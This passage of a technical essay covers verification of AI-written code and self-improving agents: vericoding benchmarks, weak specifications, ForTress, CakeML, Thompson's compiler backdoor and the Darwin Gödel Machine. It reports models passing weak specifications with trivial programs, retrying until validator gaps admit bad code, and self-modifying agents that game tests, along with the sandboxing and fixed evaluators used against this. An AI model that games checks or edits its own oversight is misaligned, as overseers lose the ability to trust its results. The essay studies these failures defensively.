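| VIPER | The tree learns from the network's choices | High reward, and proofs about the tree |
| MIPS | The program comes from the network's hidden states, and both pass tests of the task | The same tests, and a proof for binary addition |
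| A model writes down what it knows | None required | A proof |

All three prioritise the specification over the network's behaviour. This is clearly right for addition, because the specification covers everything that matters and the program should not repeat any rare mistakes the network makes.

Most goals are less complete. Suppose a network has learned from the clinic's past decisions to withhold data from firms with unresolved complaints, an unwritten practice. An extracted program could omit this practice and still have a valid proof of `!send W valid`. Leroy's stricter standard, preservation of behaviour, protects such unwritten requirements, while checking code only against a specification does not.

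The stricter standard is meaningful for a network, but not for English. The weights and the rules of machine arithmetic determine exactly what the network computes, so someone could prove that a program gives the same output. For binary addition, a computer could compare the program and the network on all 1,048,576 input pairs. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, and an exact copy would also keep the model's faults.

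If the clinic's network had also learned to treat patients differently by postcode, a faithful program would do the same. Extraction might still help by putting the bias where a person can read it, but only if the code is readable. When MIPS skipped the simplification step, its program for adding up the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198 and 483, and nobody would have guessed its purpose. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees can also grow too deep for a person to work through, even though each decision follows from explicit rules. A postcode bias could be as hard to find in such a tree as in the network's weights.

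## Which guarantees fail when the translator is learned

The proof for the three-rule arithmetic compiler relied on knowing what every expression means and what each rule does. It also took for granted that the compiler would not react to being checked. CompCert's proof makes the same assumptions on a larger scale. A learned translator breaks all three:

| Premise | Rule-based compiler | Learned translator |
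|---|---|---|
| The source has a formal semantics | The semantics of C fixes what every program may do | A goal in English has none, so someone has to write a specification first |
| The translator is a fixed set of rules | One proof by induction covers every translation | Nobody can prove such a theorem about a trained model, so each output needs its own proof |
| Errors are independent of the check | The compiler produces the same output whether or not a validator follows | The model tries again after each rejection until something passes |

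### A specification in place of the source

When the source is an English sentence, a proof can only show that the program meets a specification someone has written, and it guarantees nothing that the specification leaves out. The same is true when the source is a trained network, unless the program is meant to copy the network's mistakes too.

Once a specification exists, models have become very good at meeting it. Bursuc and colleagues call this task vericoding: a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. One of their 12,504 specifications concerns the addition of binary numbers, stored as lists of digits with the lowest digit first. In simplified form it reads:

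```
valid(add(a, b))
value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)
```

The first line requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s, and the second requires it to have the right value. For [1, 1] and [0, 1], which stand for 3 and 2, a correct program returns [1, 0, 1], which stands for 5.

The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages in between. The results from 2025 depended heavily on the language:

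| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, an extension of Rust | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

These figures are out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) retested 423 of the Lean tasks, of which GPT-5 had solved 22.5%. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under nearly the same conditions, with its reasoning mode off. Changing the working conditions helped far more than switching to the newer model. With reasoning on, the ability to search Lean's mathematical library, and its earlier attempts in view, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% with ten calls per task and 95.0% with fifty.

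Extra attempts helped most on the hardest tasks, 62 arithmetic problems with very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Yao suggests the model may keep using its first strategy for a while before it finds a better one.

Researchers have moved on to larger tasks. *Vero* (2026) has agents build whole verified repositories and counts a repository as solved only if the agent has proved every specification in it. A partial score could mislead, because a missing proof may mean that the program violates the specification. If an agent at the clinic proved nine properties out of ten but not `!send W valid`, its program could score 90% and still violate that property.

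### Wrong and empty specifications

A high success rate can also mean that the specifications are weak. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 solved 38.0% of one set of 4,006 Lean tasks, about twice its rate on the others. Bursuc and colleagues reported that set separately because its weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions. For example, if the specification for binary addition were missing its second line, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, since an empty list contains nothing but 0s and 1s.

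Models translated many of the benchmark's specifications from one formal language into another, or wrote them from documentation and ordinary code. Another model compared translations with their originals, partly to catch requirements that had been replaced with "true". Bursuc and colleagues still found faults when they inspected five successful solutions for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among solved tasks than in the benchmark as a whole.

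Yao left out the sets whose specifications came from English documentation, informal Python code, or partly from files collected from GitHub. The 95% therefore applies to the more carefully written part of the benchmark, although models had translated two of the three sets in that part into Lean.

A specification for the clinic could go wrong in several ways:

| Fault | Example | What passes |
|---|---|---|
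| Empty | `true` | Every program |
| Too weak | `!send W lookup` | A program that ignores the registry's answer |
| Impossible condition | "If a firm both has and lacks an agreement, block it" | Every program, because the case never arises |
| Misreading | `!send W on_file` | A program that accepts expired agreements |
| Contradiction | "Send every request, and never send without an agreement" | No program, once a firm without an agreement makes a request |

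A contradiction is the least dangerous of these, because a sound checker will reject every program and someone will look for the reason. *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes a system for writing verified code in Lean, counts successful disproofs as well as proofs in its solve rate. This is reasonable because a disproof can reveal that a specification requires something false.

The other faults produce no error message, so finding them takes evidence from outside the proof, such as test results. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that writes verified Dafny programs for a set of programming problems. The researchers then compile the programs to Python and run them on the problems' original tests. If a program has a valid proof but fails a test, the specification is the first thing to check. Bursuc and colleagues hid the unit tests for some tasks from the models, because a model that sees the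 tests can write a program to fit them.

### Certifying one output at a time

A trained model has no short list of rules to do induction over, so a validator has to check each output, as in Leroy's `checked_compile` and Trivet. Each guarantee covers only the output that was checked, so if the clinic's agent rewrites its program in June, the new version needs a new proof.

What counts as a proof also becomes important. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports a set-up with Claude Opus 5 that solved all 100 test tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but 89 under a stricter check that excludes solutions using disallowed axioms. The other eleven programs may well be correct, but their proofs rely on axioms that the stricter check disallows, which a reader cannot tell from the score of 100 alone.

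### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a validator wrongly accepts one bad program in 10,000. This sounds safe, but the risk also depends on how many good programs the model produces. Let g be the share of candidates that are good and e the share of bad candidates that the validator accepts. If it accepts every good candidate, then:

```
bad share of accepted programs = (1 - g) * e / (g + (1 - g) * e)
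```

With e = 1/10,000, the results are:

| Good candidates | Average number of attempts until one passes | Bad share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 50% |
| None | 10,000 | 100% |

The validator is the same in every row. On an easy task, nearly every program it accepts is good, but on a task the model can hardly ever do, an accepted program is as likely to be bad as good. If the specification contradicts itself, any program that passes does so because of a fault in the validator.

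Passing on the first attempt is therefore better evidence that a program is correct than passing after thousands of rejections, so the clinic should record the number of attempts. It could also limit attempts to 50, which would make the chance of accepting a bad program for an impossible task about 0.5%.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but models usually use the validator's messages to revise later attempts. This helps them find correct programs, but it can also lead them to gaps in the check. If feedback raised the share of bad candidates that pass to 1 in 100, about half of the accepted programs would be bad even if 1% of candidates were good.

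Bursuc and colleagues had to allow for such gaps. Like Trivet, their validation script guards against skipped proofs and altered specifications, but rules of this kind stop only the tricks that someone has thought of. The researchers also anticipated a subtler trick, in which a model opens a comment in one part of its answer and closes it in another so that the checker ignores the specification in between, but no model tried it.

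If "bad" meant "violates the specification", a proved validator with a sound kernel would make e zero. But the clinic cares about the intention, and a perfect checker still accepts programs that meet a weak specification and miss its purpose. These programs may be the easiest to find. To prove `!send W valid` for a program that blocks every request, a model only has to show that the program never sends anything, whereas the proof for a useful program has to follow the data through the lookup and the comparison. Bursuc and colleagues inspected the Dafny solutions and found that models had given trivial solutions where the specifications were weak.

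### When one model writes everything

A second kind of dependence arises if the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof. If the model misreads "in force" as "on file", it can write `!send W on_file`, a matching program and a valid proof, which the proof checker will accept.

Suppose two readers each misread such a sentence one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both misread it one time in 100. When only one of them misreads it, a program written by one will usually fail against a specification written by the other. If a single model does both jobs and reads the sentence the same way each time, the mistake goes undetected one time in ten. The rate for two different models would fall in between, because they have learned from much of the same text. The best remedy is for a person to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program and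 its proof.

### Turning a model's translations into fixed rules

Using a model to write the translator, rather than the translations, can partly restore the second premise. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to convert scientific software from Fortran to Python. Fortran is an old language that many climate and physics programs still use.

One of the pitfalls is rounding. Fortran's function `ANINT` rounds to the nearest whole number and takes halves away from zero. The obvious counterpart in NumPy, Python's numerical library, takes halves to the nearest even number. Models also proposed adding 0.5 and rounding down:

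| x | Fortran `ANINT` | NumPy `round` | `floor(x + 0.5)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| −2.5 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

A tester who tried only 2.25 and 1.5 would notice nothing. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for modelling materials, the NumPy version changed all three components of a dipole from −4 to 4.

Such errors decline only slowly as models improve. Dai and colleagues had two models translate 50 snippets containing `ANINT` or a related function, six times each. Claude Opus 4.6 got an average of 46.5 snippets wrong, and the later Opus 5.5 got 34.5 wrong. Putting the correct translation in a model's instructions doesn't reliably prevent these errors, because the model may overlook it.

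ForTress therefore turns each translation into a rule. A rule has a pattern to look for in the Fortran code, a guard that limits where the rule applies, and the Python code to put out. The system works in a loop:

1. A model proposes rules for the Fortran code at hand.
2. An ordinary program applies the rules. Where none fits, it reports the place and asks the model for a new rule instead of guessing.
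3. The Fortran and Python versions run on the same inputs, and any difference goes back to the model.
4. A model states in Lean that a rule preserves the result for every input it covers, and tries to prove or refute this.

The model refuted the rule that replaced `ANINT` with NumPy's `round`, using x = 2.5 as the counterexample, and Lean accepted the refutation. The repaired rule cuts off the fraction, then moves one step further from zero if the fraction was at least one half, so 2.5 becomes 2 and then 3. Lean accepted a proof that the repaired rule agrees with Fortran's rounding for every real number.

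A further theorem combines the proofs about single rules. It covers 34 rules for expressions and seven kinds of statement, and its proof follows the structure of the program, as the proof for arithmetic expressions did. Any program that uses only these constructs and meets the theorem's conditions gets a proof without further work. It no longer matters that a model wrote the rules, because the translator applies them without a model.

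### What the audit of the rules covers

After work on 15 scientific programs, ForTress had 193 rules. Dai and colleagues report their status in 188 audit records, some of which cover several rules or only part of one:

| Status | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved under the stated assumptions | 80 |
| Proved only under an additional condition | 41 |
| Outside the formal model, or dependent on settings that users supply | 25 |
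| Unfinished | 42 |

121 records, or 64%, have a proof. In 31 of these cases, the model reached the proof only after a counterexample led to a correction. One of the corrected rules concerned powers of whole numbers. Fortran computes 2 to the power of −1 as 0 because the result has to be a whole number, whereas Python gives 0.5.

In Fortran, the section of an array from position 1 to position −1 is empty. Python counts negative positions from the end, so a direct translation can return elements. The proof for this rule has the additional condition that the section lies within the array. Unless the rule's guard or the program's inputs ensure this, the rule is over-general, like a Soar rule that has lost a condition.

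The 25 records outside the formal model include five with a known counterexample that nobody has formalised in Lean. In one, a Fortran variable keeps its value between calls, but the proposed Python code resets it on each call.

Human experts must do two checks that Lean can't. They compare the formal descriptions of Fortran and Python with the language standards and with what real compilers do, since neither language has a complete formal semantics. They also check that each Lean statement describes the rule that actually runs. If a reviewer missed a difference, Lean could prove a theorem about a different rule from the one that runs. This review took about one person-week in total, which is little for software of this size.

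The Lean model uses exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In exact arithmetic, `floor(x + 0.5)` correctly rounds positive numbers to the nearest integer, so a rule with the guard "x is positive" could get a valid proof. But when x is 0.49999999999999994, a computer rounds the sum up to 1, and the formula returns 1 instead of 0.

ForTress relies on tests to check that results agree down to the last bit. It translated 1,015 of the 1,021 subprograms that the benchmarks used, and the results matched Fortran's exactly in every test under the recorded settings. When Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same software directly, with test results to guide it, seven calls still failed, and two of the 17 benchmarks gave no reliable comparison. The direct method also cost $1,721, compared with $960 for ForTress, because it could not reuse rules.

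ForTress restores the second premise for a source that nearly satisfies the first, since Fortran has a written standard and anyone in doubt can run the original program to see what it does. The clinic's sentence has no standard and no program to run, so the method can't help with the stage of SIGIL where a model reads the English.

### Keeping the specification and discarding the code

If a model can write a program and its proof for a few dollars, the specification becomes the valuable part. Chlipala argues in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* that programmers should treat it that way. A SQL query describes the records someone wants, and the database works out a plan for fetching them. Programmers save their queries but not the plans, which the database can make again. In the same way, a team could keep and audit its specifications, and regenerate the code with a new proof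 whenever the requirements change.

This works only if every program that meets the specification is acceptable. To test this, Chlipala suggests in *Rewrite all the code all the time* imagining that one contractor writes the specification and a bitter rival may deliver any program that satisfies it. The clinic's `!send W valid` fails the test because the rival could deliver a program that blocks every request. If the clinic adds "send the data if the answer is valid", the rival could deliver a program that sends it a year later. The clinic then adds a deadline, and keeps revising the specification until no harmful reading is left.

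Chlipala thinks English will not pass this test, even when it follows a template. EARS, a format for requirements, gives words such as WHEN and SHALL a fixed meaning and leaves the rest in ordinary language. For example, "WHEN an agreement is in force, the agent SHALL send the data" doesn't define "in force". In Chlipala's view, models may help draft a specification as long as the final review is of the formal text.

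People may have less to review than it seems. Large systems have many internal specifications, but a proof about the whole system exposes mistakes in them. Suppose the clinic requires that no data go to a firm without a valid entry in the registry, and the specification of the lookup component mistakenly lets it return "valid" for unknown firms. The proof of the clinic's requirement would then fail, exposing the mistake. People would still have to review the top-level requirement and the description of outside systems, such as the registry, and Chlipala would concentrate testing there.

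One reader objected that language models can also serve as verifiers and can judge far more than formal tools can, although they make more errors. Chlipala agreed that this may be acceptable where security isn't critical. But such a verifier's approval becomes much less reliable when the translator retries until a program passes. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of bad programs and only 5% of the candidates are good, about half of what it accepts will be bad.

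Regeneration can also drop behaviour that users depend on but nobody has written down, such as the clinic's habit of withholding data from firms with unresolved complaints. Chlipala mainly answers that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help to avoid them. That is little help to a clinic that discovers the habit only after a new version has dropped it. The clinic would do better to compare the old and new programs on past requests before switching.

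### From the specification to the world

Even a perfect specification of a program's behaviour does not show whether the registry is accurate. This gap is central to a dispute about how much formal methods can contribute to AI safety. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a proof that an AI system meets that specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to run only proved code takes a similar approach.

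Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. The engineers of the Perseverance rover used a formal tool to check the software for its landing on Mars. The check showed that certain internal bugs would not make the software fail, but it could not show that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

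Dickson's harder example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. AI models now write proofs far more easily than when Dickson wrote, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the proof would still need an accurate description of biology, which we lack.

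One critical response to Dickson's essay points out that the proposals asked for something narrower, such as DNA machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is a specification that a program can check. This correction is fair, but part of Dickson's point still holds, because the proof would cover only the listed sequences and a dangerous one that nobody had listed would pass.

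The discussion continued in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and other critics. One commenter called "risible" the claim that people will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. The same commenter welcomed plans to monitor systems while they run, but considered them pointless for anyone who believed in a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful alongside a proof, however, because it can check the proof's assumptions. A proof for the clinic's program might assume that the registry is never more than a day out of date, and a monitor could check this every morning and stop the program if the registry is older. Another commenter thought most of the proposals premature but saw real value in using AI to improve the security of ordinary software.

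Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcoming AI-written software with proofs but denying that it can replace work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds argues that building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. This is a serious problem for the plan to run only proved code, because that plan rules out using AI for tasks that lack a specification, such as recognising patient data.

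Funders have taken up the part that the two sides largely agree on. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, a British government research agency, describes an open-source toolkit meant to let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work quickly and at scale. One of its research questions is how to widen the range of systems that people can model formally and state safety requirements for.

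## Systems that compile their own successors

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so that each version can compile the next. An AI agent that rewrites its own program is similar because the program produced in one round does the rewriting in the next. Each rewrite therefore has to preserve the goal, and an error in one can spread to all the later ones.

### Induction over compilers

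A proof of semantic preservation covers every program in the source language, including the compiler if it is written in that language. On this basis, *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026) argues that a verified compiler can compile itself any number of times and remain correct.

Let c0 be a correct executable compiler, and let s1, s2 and s3 be the source code of later versions. With c0(s1) for what c0 produces from s1, the chain looks like this:

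```
c1 = c0(s1)
c2 = c1(s2)
c3 = c2(s3)
```

Suppose someone has proved that s1, s2 and s3 each describe a correct compiler. Since c0 is correct, c1 behaves as s1 requires, so c1 is also a correct compiler. The same argument applies to c2 and c3, and by induction to a chain of any length.

If the source never changes, one proof by induction covers every round of compilation, but the compiler soon stops improving. The first round may turn a slow executable into a fast one, and after that a deterministic compiler just reproduces itself. To improve it further, someone has to change the source and prove the new version correct, and the induction saves no work on the new parts.

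The chain also preserves only the properties that the theorem covers, so running time, memory use and secrecy can get worse from one round to the next. Chlipala therefore challenges researchers to build a compiler that compiles itself, searches large numbers of alternative programs in parallel, and has proofs of these properties too. Compilers suit this experiment because they have long helped to improve themselves and have a clear definition of correctness.

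CompCert can't compile its own successors because it compiles C, and its developers wrote most of it in Rocq's own language. Chlipala's project Fiat Cryptography includes a compiler for part of Rocq's language, but that part is too small to write the compiler in.

### How CakeML compiles itself

CakeML is the name of a programming language based on Standard ML and of its compiler. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues wrote in *CakeML* (2014) that, to their knowledge, this was the first formally verified compiler to compile itself.

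CakeML's developers define the compiler as a mathematical function, `compile`, inside the proof assistant HOL4. To obtain an executable file from it, Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend*, proceed as follows:

1. They prove that `compile` preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates.
2. A tool turns the definition of `compile` into a CakeML program, P, and proves that P computes the same function.
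3. HOL4 works out `compile(P)` by logical inference. This produces a theorem of the form `compile(P) = these bytes`.
4. By step 1, the bytes behave as P does. By step 2, P computes `compile`. The bytes are therefore a correct compiler in machine code.

CompCert has no counterpart to step 3, so it depends on Rocq's extractor and the OCaml compiler. *Misquoted No More* (2026) mentions a newer verified compiler from Rocq's language to one of OCaml's intermediate languages. Using it could shorten the unproved part of that path.

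Running a compiler by logical inference is slow. Step 2 took about nine hours, and step 3 took between 24 and 30 hours. Assigning variables to registers this way proved infeasible, so an ordinary program found the assignment and HOL4 only checked it. CompCert does much the same. Because HOL4 checks the assignment, this step adds no assumptions to the final theorem.

The result could still be correct even if CakeML's formal semantics contained an error. Suppose the semantics mistakenly defined `a - b` as b − a. In step 2, the tool would have to write every subtraction backwards to prove that P computes `compile`. In step 1, the compiler would have to translate `a - b` into code for b − a. The two reversals would cancel, so the final bytes would still compute the right function. Chlipala's *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* counts this among the general advantages of proving a whole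 system together. A programmer who wrote CakeML code by hand, expecting ordinary subtraction, would still get wrong answers.

The theorem allows the compiler to stop early if it runs out of memory, and it covers only one round of self-compilation. Tan and colleagues considered applying their correctness theorem a second time, to the programs that the new executable produces, but they have not done so, mainly because they saw little gain without a formal account of linking and loading. Chlipala's induction is a sound argument for later rounds, but nobody has checked its details by machine for CakeML.

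### A fault that no source file contains

The induction must start from a correct compiler, and reading source code can't establish that the first executable is correct. Thompson (1984) demonstrated this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* with a C compiler written in C.

Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, a control character with the number 11, which C programmers write as `\v`. Before the compiler can handle `\v`, a programmer has to put the number into its source:

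| Round | Line in the compiler's source | Where the number 11 is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `if (c == 'v') return 11;` | In the source and the new executable |
| 2 | `if (c == 'v') return '\v';` | Only in the executable |
| 3 and later | The same line as in round 2 | Only in the executable |

In round 2, the compiler from round 1 replaces `'\v'` with 11. Every later compiler gets the 11 from its predecessor, although the number no longer appears in the source.

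A harmful change can persist in the same way. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and made the compiled version also accept a password that Thompson knew. The other recognised the source of the compiler itself and put both pieces back into the new executable. After compiling this version once and installing it, a programmer can delete both pieces from the source. Anyone who then compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets a new compiler that still contains both pieces.

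A compiler like this could recognise the clinic's five lines and leave out the comparison with "valid" for one firm. Even if the clinic proved that its source satisfies `!send W valid`, the executable would still send that firm data without an agreement.

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force study of the Multics operating system. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) identifies the study as a 1974 report by Karger and Schell. According to Wheeler, Thompson's compiler deceived another group at Bell Labs and nobody ever detected the attack. But *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on Thompson's lecture, reports that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, because the planted code mishandled a piece of text.

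A common test for compilers would not have caught the corruption. Developers compile the compiler with itself, use the result to compile it again, and compare the two outputs. The outputs of a corrupted compiler can match because it inserts the same code each time.

### Wheeler's double compilation

Wheeler's method brings in a second, independent compiler. Let A be the executable under suspicion and s its published source, and suppose that A came from compiling s with an earlier copy of A. Let T be a trusted compiler from elsewhere. The procedure has three steps:

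```
X = T(s)
Y = X(s)
compare Y with A, byte for byte
```

X and A usually consist of different bytes, because T and A generate different machine code from the same source. But if A does what s describes, as X does, then the two must produce the same output from the same input. X compiles s into Y, and A compiles s into another copy of A, so Y and A should be identical.

If A carries Thompson's code, X doesn't, because T never inserted it. Y then lacks the code too, and the comparison fails.

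The method depends on several conditions:

- T, the machine it runs on and the program that compares the files must contain nothing that affects this particular test. T may be slow, and it may even be malicious in ways that don't matter here.
- T must give every construct in s the meaning that s relies on, including any non-standard extensions of the language.
- The compiler that s describes must be deterministic. Wheeler advises first checking that A really does reproduce itself from s, which often fails because developers have not recorded all the settings they used.
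- Someone still has to read s. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, and the source may itself be harmful.

Wheeler proved the method correct under formal versions of its assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a planted fault. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both A and every trusted compiler anyone uses for the test. A compiler that has been proved correct can serve as T even if it lacks the optimisations people want for everyday use.

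The HOL4 theorem prover produces CakeML's first executable by logical inference, so the executable does not inherit faults from an earlier CakeML compiler. However, HOL4 is itself a compiled program, and a fault in the compiler that built it could in principle affect the proof.

Double compilation is hard to apply to a language model that writes its own successor, because a second model given the same instructions would write a different program. The two programs could both be good or both be bad. The method could still check any later stage in which fixed rules turn the model's program into machine code.

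### Trusting a successor's proofs

In Chlipala's chain, people or their tools prove a fixed kind of theorem before each new version runs, so the compilers themselves don't have to prove anything. An agent that chooses its actions by proof faces a harder problem. Suppose it acts only when it can prove an action safe, and it must decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it has to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true.

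Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, a set of lecture notes, explains the core of it. Let F be the formal system in which both the agent and its successor reason:

1. The agent wants to prove in F that every action the successor takes is safe.
2. All it knows about a future action x is that the successor will have proved "x is safe" in F.
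3. It therefore needs to prove in F: "if F proves that x is safe, then x is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, F can prove this only if F also proves "x is safe".
5. The agent would have to be able to prove each action safe itself, which is the work it wanted to hand over.

If F proved the statement in step 3 for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including sending data to a firm with no agreement.

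Löb's theorem holds for any formal system that has the usual rules of logic and can express basic arithmetic. For any statement P, if F proves "if F proves P, then P", then F proves P. nLab's *Löb's theorem* calls it a generalisation of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. It also follows from Gödel's theorem in a few steps:

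1. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P".
2. Let G be F with the extra assumption that P is false.
3. In G, it follows that F does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true.
4. If F does not prove P, adding "P is false" to F leads to no contradiction. G therefore proves that G is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, G must be inconsistent.
6. So F together with "P is false" leads to a contradiction, which means that F proves P.

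### Partial answers

A system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that an agent relying on this would have to give each successor a weaker logic than its own. This conflicts with the goal of having agents improve. With ten systems, each able to prove only the weaker ones reliable, the chain ends after nine successors.

Simple repairs can cause other errors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in one logical model, naive approaches either fail to give the agent enough trust in itself or let it postpone an important task forever. Fallenstein and Soares call the second failure the procrastination paradox. Suppose the clinic's agent must file a report at some point, with no deadline. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either file the report or have a proof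 that a later version will. The report gets filed either way, so today's version can wait. If every version reasons like this, none of them files the report.

In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a report in which Fallenstein and Soares returned to the problem, which they named Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict every action of a more intelligent successor would already be as intelligent as the successor, so an agent has to reason about such a successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that use formal proofs because such agents were the best available model of this reasoning, although they thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

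Fallenstein and Kumar then implemented a limited form of self-trust in HOL4. Their method lets HOL4 go from "P is provable" to P, but only with an additional axiom, which states that there is an infinite collection large enough to contain a model of everything HOL's ordinary logic describes. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) discusses an axiom of this type in earlier work that verified HOL within HOL. The result doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the stronger system with the axiom is used to justify trusting the weaker one without it. By assuming an endless hierarchy of such collections, Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method to systems that replace themselves.

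Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that such agents would keep their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome. These results are only mathematical models so far and guarantee nothing about working AI systems.

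### Why compiler proofs avoid the obstacle

A compiler's theorem and the statement that an agent needs about its successor have different subjects:

```
Compiler: for every program p, compile(p) behaves like p
Agent:    for every statement P, if F proves P, then P is true
```

HOL4 can prove the compiler's theorem by going through the compiler's rules one at a time, as in the proof for arithmetic expressions. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the compiler's theorem is about programs and does not depend on whether HOL4's proofs are reliable in general.

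An agent could use the same approach for its own code. Suppose the clinic allows the agent to install a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that this version satisfies `!send W valid` and sends the data whenever the answer is valid. Each proof is about the behaviour of one program, so no version has to prove that the checker is reliable. People who trust the checker can conclude that every installed version meets the goal. The obstacle would return if the agent could replace the checker but had to prove in the same logic that the new one was reliable.

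Applying the checker to itself would not remove the need for trust. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a bug in a proof assistant might let it prove that it has no bug. A loop between CakeML and HOL4 would have the same limit. The loop was also incomplete, at least in 2019, because HOL4, which is written in ML, needed features that CakeML did not support, according to *Metamath Zero* (2019).

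### From proofs to tests

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goals. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that implementing it was not feasible until capable language-model agents arrived, and later systems dropped the proof requirement.

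*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that proving a change makes an AI system better is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. Compiler writers avoid this difficulty because they prove only that a change preserves behaviour, and can measure separately whether it improves speed.

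The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and changes its own code accordingly.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

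Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks:

| | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, repairs to existing software | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |

These scores are low by today's standards, but the language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes in the code around it. The new agents could view selected lines instead of whole files, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best. When only the original agent could make changes, progress soon levelled off.

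The gains also carried over to a newer model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. The best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not encountered during development. This is good evidence that the agents had become better at programming in general.

It is not evidence that they kept any other property. Most new agents attempted at most 60 tasks, and a fault that appears in one task in 100 has about a 55% chance of not appearing in any of 60. Tests are even less likely to catch the loss of a requirement they don't measure. If the clinic selected agents by how many requests they completed, an agent that skipped the registry lookup would score at least as well as one that performed it.

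Selecting agents by their test results has sometimes rewarded them for gaming the tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits desired properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the problem. They isolated the agents from other systems, limited their running time and recorded every change. They also suggest making part of the system unmodifiable so that this part can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. In their experiments, the agents could not change the procedure that chose parent agents and maintained the archive.

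Some later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by its descendants' performance, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In Hyperagents, another successor, the agents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Each additional part that an agent can edit may stop protecting the original goal.

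### How small errors add up

Let f be the fidelity of a round, meaning the probability that it preserves a given goal. If errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the probability that the goal survives n rounds is f multiplied by itself n times:

| Fidelity per round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
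| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

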